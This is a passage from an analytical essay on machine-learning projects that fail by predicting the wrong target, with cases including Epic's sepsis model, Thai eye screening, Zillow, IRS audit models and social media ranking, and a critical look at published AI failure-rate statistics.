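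Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different type of model, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the team counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and for the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors. Wong and colleagues write that the new version addressed earlier concerns about method. Because Epic changed several things at once, nobody can tell from these results how much of the gain came from a better-posed task rather than a better model.

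Even the new version is hard to use. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. In another evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUC was 0.86 when calculated per hospital stay but 0.62 when calculated per prediction. At the prediction level, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses handle alerts one at a time, so 0.62 is probably closer to their experience of the tool. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients were more likely to survive. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

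### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had a much better target. Specialists can see the disease in a photograph of the retina, and Thailand's health ministry wanted to find it early. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take ten weeks. The model was more than 90 per cent accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

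For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use Google's system in 11 Thai clinics. To avoid mistakes, Google had designed the system to reject any photograph that wasn't clear enough to grade. The clinics were busy and often poorly lit, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image, and where the internet was slow, a clinic might screen only ten patients in two hours.

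Accuracy tests on usable photographs can't reveal this problem. An earlier Thai validation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), analysed 25,326 "gradable" images. If a clinic photographs 1,000 patients once each, and the system rejects 210 images and grades the other 790 with 95 per cent accuracy, about 750 patients will get a correct result. Grading those 790 images perfectly would add about 40 correct results, while getting usable images of the other 210 patients could add about 200.

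A model that predicted the disease grade perfectly would therefore have made little difference if it still rejected unclear photographs. If it could also grade those, it would have prevented most of the needless referrals, but not the delays from slow connections. Some photographs may be too dark for anyone to read, and only a better photograph would help in those cases. A new label would not have helped, because the old one was right.

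Google instead changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records before anyone referred the patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary journey but gave more work to the specialists, who were in short supply.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system screened 7,651 patients in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020 and was 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease. Nearly a third of the patients were referred, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor vision as well as disease. Of the three cases here, this one best supports the fourth view, because the target was sound, the model was accurate, and the difficulties came from lighting, internet connections and a referral rule.

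### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had lost about $304 million on the programme in the third quarter, after paying more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. It bought 9,680 houses that quarter and sold 3,032.

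Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said in the company's press release that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow, 2021). ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that Zillow was trying to forecast prices six months or more ahead, and that the business needed too much capital. Two weeks earlier, the company had instead blamed its pause in purchases on a backlog of renovations caused by shortages of labour and supplies, according to Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff*.

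Forecast error is only part of such a loss, because a company also chooses how much to offer and how many houses to hold. Suppose every house on a street will resell for $300,000. The company's forecasts are $20,000 too high for half of the houses and $20,000 too low for the rest, and it offers $10,000 less than each forecast. Owners who know roughly what their houses are worth will accept $310,000 and refuse $270,000. In symbols,

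E[forecast − price] = 0, but E[forecast − price | owner accepts] = $20,000

The forecasts are right on average, yet the company loses $10,000 on every house it buys. It could offer less, but then it would have to rely on owners who will take a lower price for a quick sale. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Zillow's loss arose this way. But Zillow bought more than three times as many houses as it sold that quarter, which left it with a large stock exposed to any change in prices. Bisnow's *Zillow To Shut Down Tech-Enabled Home-Flipping Operation, Slash Workforce By 25%* reported more than 9,800 unsold houses.

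A perfect forecast of resale prices would have prevented the overpayments, although it wouldn't have helped Zillow find builders. By this test, Zillow's failure was mostly one of accuracy. But the test is too lenient for projects like this one, because nobody can forecast house prices perfectly six months ahead. By the same test, a plan to make money by predicting lottery numbers would fail only because its predictions were inaccurate. For an ambitious project, one should also ask whether the best predictor anyone could realistically build would have succeeded. If Barton's explanation is right, it probably would not have at the prices and volumes Zillow had chosen. In that case, the mistake was to stake so much money on forecasts that couldn't be accurate enough, and a better data team could not have fixed it.

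### Bad data or the wrong question

People who blame data and people who blame formulation often have the same fault in mind. Raji and colleagues list problem formulation among engineers' choices and put the choice of target variable under design failures. They put unsuitable proxies for things that can't be measured under impossible tasks, and Epic's model under implementation failures. Epic's label could plausibly go under any of these three headings.

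Sambasivan and colleagues report a similar case. A developer of credit and insurance models in India told them that the "ground truth" was inaccurate in 10 to 15 per cent of past insurance claims, because the insurer had made the wrong decision. They count this as a data problem, but a model trained on those records learns which claims the insurer would accept. That is the wrong target if the aim is to find valid claims.

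One test for bad data is whether a careful clerk who followed the recording rules would have written the same thing. If a hospital enters the wrong billing code, the clerk would correct it, so the record is bad data. If a doctor never recognizes a patient's sepsis, a careful clerk will enter no code for it. The billing record is then accurate, and the mistake was to use it as a record of disease. Epic's label had both faults, because hospitals bill inconsistently and even consistent billing leaves out the cases doctors miss. Singh said of Epic, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." He didn't accuse the company of getting its analysis wrong.

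Cleaner records would fix only the inconsistent billing. Wong and colleagues used a standard clinical definition instead of billing codes. That definition counts a patient only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so their results also leave out sepsis that nobody treated. To count those cases, a hospital would have to pay doctors to review the files of people nobody had suspected of having sepsis.

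## How often the wrong problem is the cause

People who blame data and people who blame formulation can both cite examples, so settling the dispute would take a count of how often each is the cause. Consultancies and research institutes have published many failure rates for AI projects, but none of them measures how often a wrong target was to blame. The rates range from about 30 per cent to more than 80 per cent, mainly because each source defines failure differently.

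*Enterprise AI Deployment Failures and Outcomes in 2026* (2026), a review by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, compares the best-known figures. RAND, an American research institute, asked data scientists and engineers why projects fail. MIT NANDA, a research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for a measurable financial return. S&P Global, which sells financial data, asked about abandoned projects, and the consulting firm McKinsey asked whether AI had affected profits. Raji and colleagues, whose taxonomy supports the fourth view, instead collected cases where a system had broken down or done harm.

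| Source | What it counts | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Interviewees' opinions | Whatever the interviewee regards as a failed project |
| MIT NANDA, 2025 | Organizations | No measurable effect on profit and loss |
| S&P Global, 2025 | Companies and their projects | Abandonment before full use |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Companies | No reported effect on operating profit |
| Raji and colleagues, 2022 | Incidents | The technology did not work |

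The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness would probably count as a success on most of these definitions, because hospitals bought it and relied on it for large numbers of patients. A company that drops a weak idea after a month's trial adds to S&P Global's total, even though trials are meant to find weak ideas. An interviewee at a drug company makes a similar point in Packt's *Why AI projects fail*, where he or she says that more than 80 per cent of vaccines fail and nobody complains. Even an exact failure rate would therefore not set an upper limit on the number of projects that solved the wrong problem.

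### RAND's 65 interviews

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) covers problem formulation in the most detail. Between August and December 2023, its researchers interviewed 50 people from industry and 15 academics, all with at least five years' experience of building models. They identified five root causes of failure: people in industry misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem that AI is supposed to solve; organizations lack the data to train a good model; they lack the infrastructure to manage data and deploy models; teams chase new technology instead of solving their users' problems; and some problems are too hard for AI.

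One of the examples, which ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* describes, is a pricing model. Business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. The data scientists don't know the business well, so they may build one that maximizes sales when the leaders needed profit. Suppose the product costs $10 to make. At $12 the company sells 1,000 and earns $2,000, at $20 it sells 500 and earns $5,000, and at $40 it sells 50 and earns $1,500. A model that forecasts sales perfectly but aims for the most sales will recommend $12. (The example says the leaders need the price with the "greatest profit margin", which is also a wrong target if one takes it literally, because the margin on each sale is largest at $40.)

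RAND's second cause, lack of data, partly overlaps with the first. For example, RAND counts it as a data failure when an online shop has logged which links customers clicked but not which products were on the screen at the time. But a model trained on that log can't separate what customers like from what the shop chose to show them, which is close to the problem with the pneumonia records.

*AI Apocalypse*, an article on the study, quotes RAND as calling misunderstandings about a project's purpose "the most common reasons for AI project failure". The closest supporting figure comes from IntuitionLabs, which reports that 84 per cent of interviewees gave a failure of leadership as the primary reason. The base is probably the 50 people from industry, since 42 out of 50 is exactly 84 per cent and no whole number out of 65 rounds to it. Leadership failures include misunderstanding the problem,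 but also inflated expectations, impatience and shifting priorities, so the share who put the wrong problem first could be anything up to 84 per cent.

The figure is also a share of people rather than projects. An engineer who has worked on 20 projects counts as much as one who has worked on three, and each gives an overall impression instead of judging particular projects.

Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of RAND's interviewees were engineers who weren't managers, so the results may exaggerate the failings of leaders. Engineers have an obvious motive for thinking that a project failed because someone above them explained it badly. The results may also be biased in the other direction, because engineers often choose the label themselves and may not notice, or not volunteer, that their choice was the mistake. RAND's study is decent evidence that experienced practitioners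 see confusion about purpose as common and serious, but it doesn't show how often a team understood the purpose and still picked a bad proxy.

### Where "more than 80 per cent" came from

In its August 2024 newsletter, RAND wrote that "by some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail", twice the rate for IT projects without AI. This is RAND's most quoted figure, but it didn't come from RAND's interviews. They couldn't have produced a failure rate because RAND selected people to interview and didn't follow a sample of projects.

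The most likely origin of the failure-rate figure is a magazine column, *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022). Kahn mentioned a "slew of recent surveys" in which business leaders put the rate at between 83 and 92 per cent, but didn't name the surveys. The column was about Arijit Sengupta, whose company, Aible, sells software that it promises will bring results within 30 days.

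Sengupta blames failures on wrong targets. A model that predicts likely customers can raise its accuracy by picking only the near-certain ones, and a business that keeps retraining on those customers will eventually have too few to survive. Sengupta's evidence is a contest to decide when a hospital should discharge patients, using records of 56,000 people. School pupils try to make the hospital money, while university data science students try to make accurate predictions, and the pupils have won every time. But the pupils also use Aible's software and the students don't have to, so the contest can't show whether the pupils won because of their target or the software.

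The figure changed as other writers repeated it. In ITPro's article, "more than 80 percent" became "as many as 80%", which turned a minimum into a maximum. TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* presented the figure as a claim from new research. It also credited RAND with a different figure, 84 per cent, which is the share of business leaders who expect AI to have a significant impact on their organization. MyBusinessFuture, a German business site, gives the failure rate as 80.3 per cent and says it comes from a meta-analysis of 65 AI initiatives. These are presumably RAND's interviewees. No number of failures out of 65 gives 80.3 per cent, since 52 would be 80.0 per cent and 53 would be 81.5.

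Rework's *Anti-Patterns* attributes to RAND a study of more than 2,400 AI deployments in which 73 per cent of failed projects had no agreed definition of success. No RAND document appears to support either number. RAND's 2024 report is 20 pages long and based on interviews.

*The AI Failure Pattern Library* (Sneider, 2026) cites a dataset of more than 2,400 initiatives, which it credits to a firm called Pertama Partners. It reports that the median failed project in that dataset showed 2.3 overlapping patterns of failure. A median of whole numbers is normally a whole number or ends in .5, so 2.3 is probably some other kind of average. A reader would need to know how Pertama chose its projects and who judged why they failed before relying on any of these figures.

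### Returns, abandonment and profits

MIT NANDA's 2025 report had more influence on investors. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) wrote that its headline claim about generative AI drove many technology companies' shares sharply lower that week. The researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives, conducted 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses at conferences. These sources can give a rough impression of the companies they covered, but they aren't a random sample of companies or projects.

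The 95 per cent also depends on an odd denominator. Robert Wiblin, who reread the report, points out that 80 per cent of the companies had never piloted a custom AI tool. Another 5 per cent had succeeded with one. Dividing by the companies that had actually tried gives

success rate among pilots = 5 / 20 = 25 per cent

About 75 per cent of these companies had not met a strict standard for success within six months. The 5 per cent may also represent only two or three organizations, if it came from the interviews alone.

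Kahn reports that the researchers blamed the underlying technology for failure less than the headline suggested. This does little to distinguish between the four views, because a good model can fail either because it has the wrong target or because nobody uses it.

S&P Global surveyed 1,006 managers and specialists in North America and Europe. The share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2025. On average, organizations scrapped 46 per cent of their projects between a first trial and broad adoption. It's more likely that companies started many more speculative projects once generative AI had made trials cheap than that they became so much worse at choosing targets in a single year. The survey figures aren't enough to confirm this.

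McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, compared with 39 per cent in the 2025 survey. (IntuitionLabs dates the 37 per cent to November 2025, but it quotes the words "essentially unchanged from 2025", which are unlikely to have been written that year.) These figures don't measure how often companies solve the wrong problem. The other 63 per cent must include companies whose AI does what they wanted, but on too small a scale to affect profits. A harmful target can also raise profits, as it would for the university that split up a needy student's scholarship.

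Surveys that ask about causes don't separate them well either. Gartner, a technology research and advisory company, predicted in 2024 that companies would abandon at least 30 per cent of generative AI projects after a first trial, partly because of "unclear business value". A project can lack business value because it predicts the wrong thing, because it predicts badly or because nobody uses it, so the label doesn't identify the cause. In a 2023 O'Reilly survey, 53 per cent of respondents named finding an appropriate use case as a barrier to getting beyond a trial, more than any other barrier. That is slightly closer to solving the wrong problem, but a company that can't find a use for AI hasn't yet chosen a problem to solve.

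### What practitioners can tell us

*Why Data Science Projects Fail* (2023), published by INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research and analytics, makes a stronger claim about formulation. In it, Douglas Gray, an analyst who began at American Airlines in 1987, calls failure to understand the business problem the "no. 1 reason" projects fail, "in my experience". Gray also cites a Gartner prediction that only 20 per cent of analytic insights would deliver business outcomes through 2022. This forecast, too, could have turned into the popular belief that 80 per cent of projects fail.

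INFORMS's *Asking the Right Questions* (September 2026) says three studies, including RAND's, "converged" on the finding that projects fail for predictable reasons unrelated to the algorithm's sophistication. It lists unclear goals first but gives no frequencies. The other two studies date from 2019 and 2021, and its three examples come from a 2025 book that Gray co-wrote, so it adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

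Only one of the three examples is mainly about problem formulation. A large retailer set out to build a "personalization" engine, but its executives couldn't agree on what personalization meant. The project grew in several directions, key staff moved to other work, and nobody could run a controlled test because nobody had defined success. Users went back to doing the job by hand. The other examples are the Thai eye-screening system and a financial company's credit model that never got past its trial. The credit model beat the company's existing actuarial forecasts, but the actuaries resisted it, security rules blocked the team's shared workspace, and the executive who had backed it left.

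The retailer failed to formulate the problem because its executives never settled what to predict. The project had no target, rather than a wrong one, so we can't test whether a perfect predictor would have succeeded. A survey answer such as "unclear goals" groups this kind of project with those that have a clear goal but a misleading proxy, like the hospital's. The remedies differ, because the retailer needed its executives to reach a decision, while the hospital needed a new label.

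The most direct evidence comes from a single company. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes how Arvind Karunakaran, an engineering professor, and two colleagues spent October 2019 to December 2023 with software developers at a multinational fashion company. They followed several AI projects as the work unfolded, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories of why a project failed. Karunakaran traces the trouble to the "very early stages of interaction between developers and other employees", when most problem formulation takes place. However, a study of one firm can't establish how often this happens at others.

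No study published in 2026 appears to have classified the cause of each failure in a representative set of projects. The analysis of 125 agent-skill failures classified each case, but it covered only functional failures. Together, these sources make it likely that confusion about goals is a common cause of failure, but they don't show whether wrong targets cause a tenth of failures or half.

### Why the known cases can't supply the number

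Another approach is to count public cases, but the result depends on who collected them. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) disputes the 95 per cent figure because Futuriom's own database of more than 130 public case studies looks completely different, with companies reporting gains and direct returns. Companies publish case studies about projects that went well, so the database would look like this even if most projects failed. The incident database that Raji and colleagues used has the opposite bias, because journalists report breakdowns and harm.

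The same thing happens within failures. Let s be the true share of failed projects that had a wrong target, w the chance that such a failure becomes public, and o the chance that any other failure does. Then

share among public failures = s × w / [s × w + (1 − s) × o]

Suppose s, the share of failures caused by wrong targets, is 20 per cent. Journalists might report 10 per cent of other failures but only 1 per cent of those caused by wrong targets, which are harder to see from outside. Wrong targets would then make up about 2 per cent of the failures in the news. Fairness researchers might write up 5 per cent of wrong-target failures and 0.5 per cent of others, so wrong targets would make up about 71 per cent of the failures in their papers. Both groups could describe every case correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about what usually goes wrong.

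Even insiders can fail to notice that a model has the wrong target. An organization that compares its predictions only with the label will probably count the project as a success.

A useful register of machine learning projects would have to enrol each project when an organization approves it, before anyone knows how it will turn out. It would record the project's goal in plain words, the label, the decision the prediction was meant to inform, and what would count as success. IntuitionLabs recommends fixing success and stopping thresholds "before results are known where practical", which makes it harder to redefine success later. After deployment, the register would also need to record the model's accuracy, whether staff used the model, and at least one outcome that doesn't come from the label.

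People outside a project should judge why it failed, because the organization's own account isn't enough. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, for example, was flattering. The outside judges should be free to name several causes, since a project can have more than one. Epic's sepsis model, for example, had both a poor label and poor predictions.

Such a register wouldn't have to be enormous. If a fifth of failures came from wrong targets, a random sample of 250 failed projects would measure that share to within about 5 percentage points, provided the judges could reliably tell the causes apart. Checking a sample of the apparent successes as well would take the most work, because someone would have to collect a second outcome for models that their owners are happy with, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared a cost model's scores with blood tests.

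## Whether a better target repairs the damage

People who blame the label mainly claim that the failures it causes are easy to repair, so they can accept that nobody knows how many there are. The hospital study supports their claim. A new label removed 84 per cent of the racial gap in illness among patients with equal scores, though it was tested only on existing records. Attempts to change the target for knee X-rays, tax audits and social media feeds provide more evidence about the trade-offs of such a repair and how it can go wrong.

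### Pain instead of a radiologist's grade

Doctors usually use a radiologist's grade of the X-ray to judge how badly osteoarthritis, a joint disease, has damaged a knee. At the same grade, Black patients report more pain than White patients. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grading system misses.

A team that included Obermeyer and Mullainathan trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported, instead of training it to reproduce the radiologists' grades. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the data came from people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The team trained the network on 2,877 people and checked it on another 1,295.

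The test was how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could explain. In the equation

pain = a + b × Black + c × severity

"Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, so b is how much more pain Black patients report, on average, than others whose knees look equally bad. The better a measure captures whatever causes the extra pain, the smaller b becomes. Radiologists' grades explained 9 per cent of the gap and the network's scores explained 43 per cent. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, they would report 9.1 points more than White patients with the same grade, and 5.7 points more than White patients with the same network score. *Assessing Pain Research*, a review of methods in the field, reports that the network predicted pain 61 per cent better than traditional measures, and calls the result uncommon because machine learning more often preserves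 or widens such disparities.

This is good evidence that the old label missed something in the knee, since the network had only the image. But the improvement depended on training the network on patients of varied race and income, as well as on the new label. More than half of the gap remains unexplained, and nobody in the study got different treatment because of a score. A knee can also hurt for a reason that surgery won't fix, so a hospital that used the scores to choose patients for knee replacements would still need to know whom the operation helps.

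### Which unpaid tax to look for

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They used records of about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. Because the IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, they inferred the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods.

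Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax claimants owe, the government pays them the difference. Claimants can underpay by hiding income or by taking a credit they aren't entitled to, for instance for a child who lives elsewhere. The main IRS programme for auditing these claimants was designed to find overclaimed credits.

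To estimate what a different target would find, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits that the IRS had conducted, almost line by line, on a random sample of taxpayers. Ordinary audits can't support this estimate because they reveal nothing about the people the IRS doesn't select. They trained two models on the credit claimants in the random sample, one to predict overclaimed credits and the other to predict all unpaid tax. They then simulated auditing the 1.45 per cent of claimants that each model ranked highest, the same share that the IRS audits. For comparison, they ranked claimants by what the random audits had found.

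| Basis for ranking claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average unpaid tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted unpaid tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Actual unpaid tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The model that targeted overclaimed credits came close to reproducing the IRS's real audit rates, which were 3.00 per cent for Black claimants and 1.04 per cent for others. The model that targeted all unpaid tax reversed the disparity and yielded about 70 per cent more unpaid tax per audit.

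The reversal happens because the people who owe the most unpaid tax have business income and hide so much of it that they seem to qualify for the credit. Most returns the total-tax model selected were of this kind, and the people who file them are disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about which children a person may claim are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that Black Americans are less likely to be married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

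Better prediction of the old target would have helped less. Even perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed would have left a gap of about 1.1 percentage points between the two audit rates, compared with 1.75 for the model. Some of the model's errors may come from poor records. Birth certificates more often lack the father's details when the child is on a Black taxpayer's return, which makes it harder to check who is entitled to claim the child.

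The new target also doesn't make audit rates equal. The total-tax model selects other claimants for audit at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants, while ranking people by the tax they actually failed to pay would give a ratio of only about two. Someone who wants to audit the people with the most unpaid tax may accept a ratio of two, but the rest of the difference comes from prediction error, which a new target doesn't remove.

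The new target also makes audits more expensive. Auditing a credit claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with about $23 for other claimants, mostly because the IRS can audit the others by post. Switching from predicted overclaims to predicted unpaid tax would raise the share of audits involving substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent, which would raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345. Each audit would find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax, so the extra spending would be well worth it if the agency had the money.

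The result could be different with a fixed budget. On these averages, the money for 1,000 audits aimed at credits, which find about $6 million, would pay for only 97 of the more expensive audits, which would find about $1 million. Those 97 would probably find somewhat more than that, because they would cover the highest-ranked returns. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants in the short term, and suggest that it could lower the cost by checking more business expenses by mail.

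### Whether people owe tax, or how much

Two years earlier, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, had used the random audits to compare targets for taxpayers of all incomes. Some of their models predicted whether a return understated the tax due by more than $200. Others predicted the amount. If δ is the understatement and X is what the IRS knows about the taxpayer, the two targets are

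P(δ > $200 | X) and E[δ | X]

Suppose one taxpayer has a 95 per cent chance of owing another $500, and a second has a 50 per cent chance of owing another $20,000. A model that predicts whether people owe more tax ranks the first taxpayer higher. A model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because the expected sum is $10,000 for the second and $475 for the first.

The team simulated auditing the 0.644 per cent of taxpayers that each model ranked highest, matching the average audit rate from 2010 to 2014. They compared random forests with a simpler statistical method similar to the one the IRS has historically used.

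| Model and target | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits finding little or nothing | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, whether people owe | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest, whether people owe | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest, how much they owe | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The first two rows show the risk of improving a model before checking its target. The random forest was much better than the simple model at finding people who owed something, but it found half as much tax. It concentrated on people with lower-middle and middle incomes, whose errors are easier to predict, and selected nobody from the top fifth. Changing its target to the amount owed moved audits towards people with high incomes and more than tripled the tax it found.

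Black and colleagues also tried keeping the old target and adding a fairness rule. When they trained the random forest to give people who had underpaid an equal chance of an audit at every income level, the tax it found fell from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion. The rule also did not move enough audits to the highest earners. In this case, changing the target worked far better than keeping the wrong target and adding a rule.

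The amount model did more harm to people who had paid the right amount or close to it. Almost one in four of its audits fell on them, compared with about one in 29 for the other random forest. For people on low incomes, an audit can also mean waiting months for a refund they need for rent.

The cost of audits can undo the shift towards richer taxpayers. Auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes may cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audit. Under a budget of $125 million instead of a fixed number of audits, the model that predicted how much people owed found $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the random forest that predicted whether they owed. If the IRS instead chose the audits with the highest predicted return per dollar spent, the first model would find $21.1 billion, but nearly all of those audits would be of people with low incomes. An agency that adopts the better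 target but ranks cases by return on investment could therefore end up auditing the same people as before.

These results come from simulations that leave out how audits deter other taxpayers from cheating and the burden an audit places on the person audited. The two studies are still strong evidence about targets, because the random audits show what the IRS would have found on returns it would not normally have checked.

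### What the tax agency changed

In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the general findings on race. It promised far fewer audits by mail of refundable credits. It also said it had changed how its scoring used information about where children live and was piloting two other ways to choose cases.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the division that handles most of these audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53 per cent from 183,607 the year before. Doing fewer audits means fewer people are wrongly selected, but it doesn't by itself change who is more likely to be selected. If the IRS cut audits of Black claimants and other claimants by the same 53 per cent, the audit rate would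 fall from 3.00 to about 1.41 per cent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to about 0.49 per cent for the others. The gap would shrink from about 2 percentage points to 0.9, but Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely to be audited.

Only one of the two pilots comes close to the change that Elzayn and colleagues tested. It began in August 2024 and uses machine learning to find doubtful business expenses on credit claimants' returns. The other uses machine learning to find people who aren't eligible for credits, so its target is much the same as the old model's. Neither had produced results by May 2025, when TIGTA also found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity. The IRS said it wanted to select people purely by their risk of noncompliance. That doesn't determine which kind of noncompliance to target, because overclaimed credits and hidden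 business income both count.

Money has since become tighter. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, after large staff cuts. According to The Washington Times (2026), Congress's auditors found that the cuts had also disrupted the agency's AI projects and that fewer audits would leave it with less data for training models. These conditions make it harder to adopt a target that requires longer audits by more experienced staff, even if that target is better.

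### Keeping the label but removing features

An organization that can't get or afford a better label may still be able to limit the damage by giving the model less information. The school district did this when it deleted the school from the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed mathematically when and why such a deletion helps.

Let Y be the label, Y\* the construct, X the features already in the model and Z a feature that the developers might add. Without Z, the best prediction of the label is r(X) = E[Y | X]. With Z, it is r(X, Z) = E[Y | X, Z]. Adding Z changes the average squared error against the construct by

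E[(r(X, Z) − Y\*)²] − E[(r(X) − Y\*)²] = E[Var(r(X, Z) | X)] − 2E[Cov(r(X, Z), Y\* | X)]

The variance measures how far Z spreads out the predictions for people who are otherwise alike. The covariance measures whether the people whose predictions rise also have more of the construct. When the label is the construct, the covariance equals the variance, so the right-hand side can't be positive and an informative feature always helps. If the label is instead a biased proxy, Z can spread out the predictions for reasons unrelated to the construct, and the error rises. Adding Z can't help if the covariance is zero or negative, as in the theorem.

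In the district, adding the school to the model's inputs moved the predictions for half of the 200 needy students from 0.5 to 1 and for the other half from 0.5 to 0. This is a variance of 0.25 among those students, who make up a tenth of all students, so the average across all students is 0.025. The covariance was zero because all 200 needed help equally, so the variance accounts for the whole rise in the error against need.

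The same thing happened when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital study's records, which Obermeyer's team had released instead of the originals to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 features and the other on 128. The smaller set left out past medical costs and demographic details but kept information about current health. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer features found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending, but between equally ill patients it can reflect who finds it easier to see a doctor.

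This repair needs no new label for training, but it requires some idea of how each feature relates to the construct. When the team applied the method to 25,918 felony arrests, they had no record of the crimes people later committed without being caught, so they simulated them. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about how it was related to crime, but not under others. They suggest that developers who can measure the true outcome for only a few people should use those cases to choose between models, even if there are too few to train one.

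### From clicks to stated preferences

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) call these behaviors "revealed preferences" because the companies treat what people do as evidence of what they want. Two companies changed their engagement targets long before researchers could test the alternatives.

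YouTube once favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, so a video that viewers abandoned after a few seconds counted for little. Misleading titles became less profitable, but watch time still measures attention, and critics later accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme videos. The evidence for this is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, so some viewers probably already wanted such videos.

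Facebook announced in January 2018 that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. In practice, the new target gave a lot of weight to comments and shares. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2021, the company's researchers found that publishers and political parties had responded with more outrage, because it attracted comments. The stated goal may have been an improvement, but counting comments rewarded angry arguments as much as friendly conversations.

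Milli and colleagues tested the more direct alternative of asking people what they wanted to see. In February 2023 they collected tweets for 806 American Twitter users, taking the first ten from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet without knowing which feed it came from.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary). They also expressed more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24, and left users feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the site, which was the company's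 measure of success.

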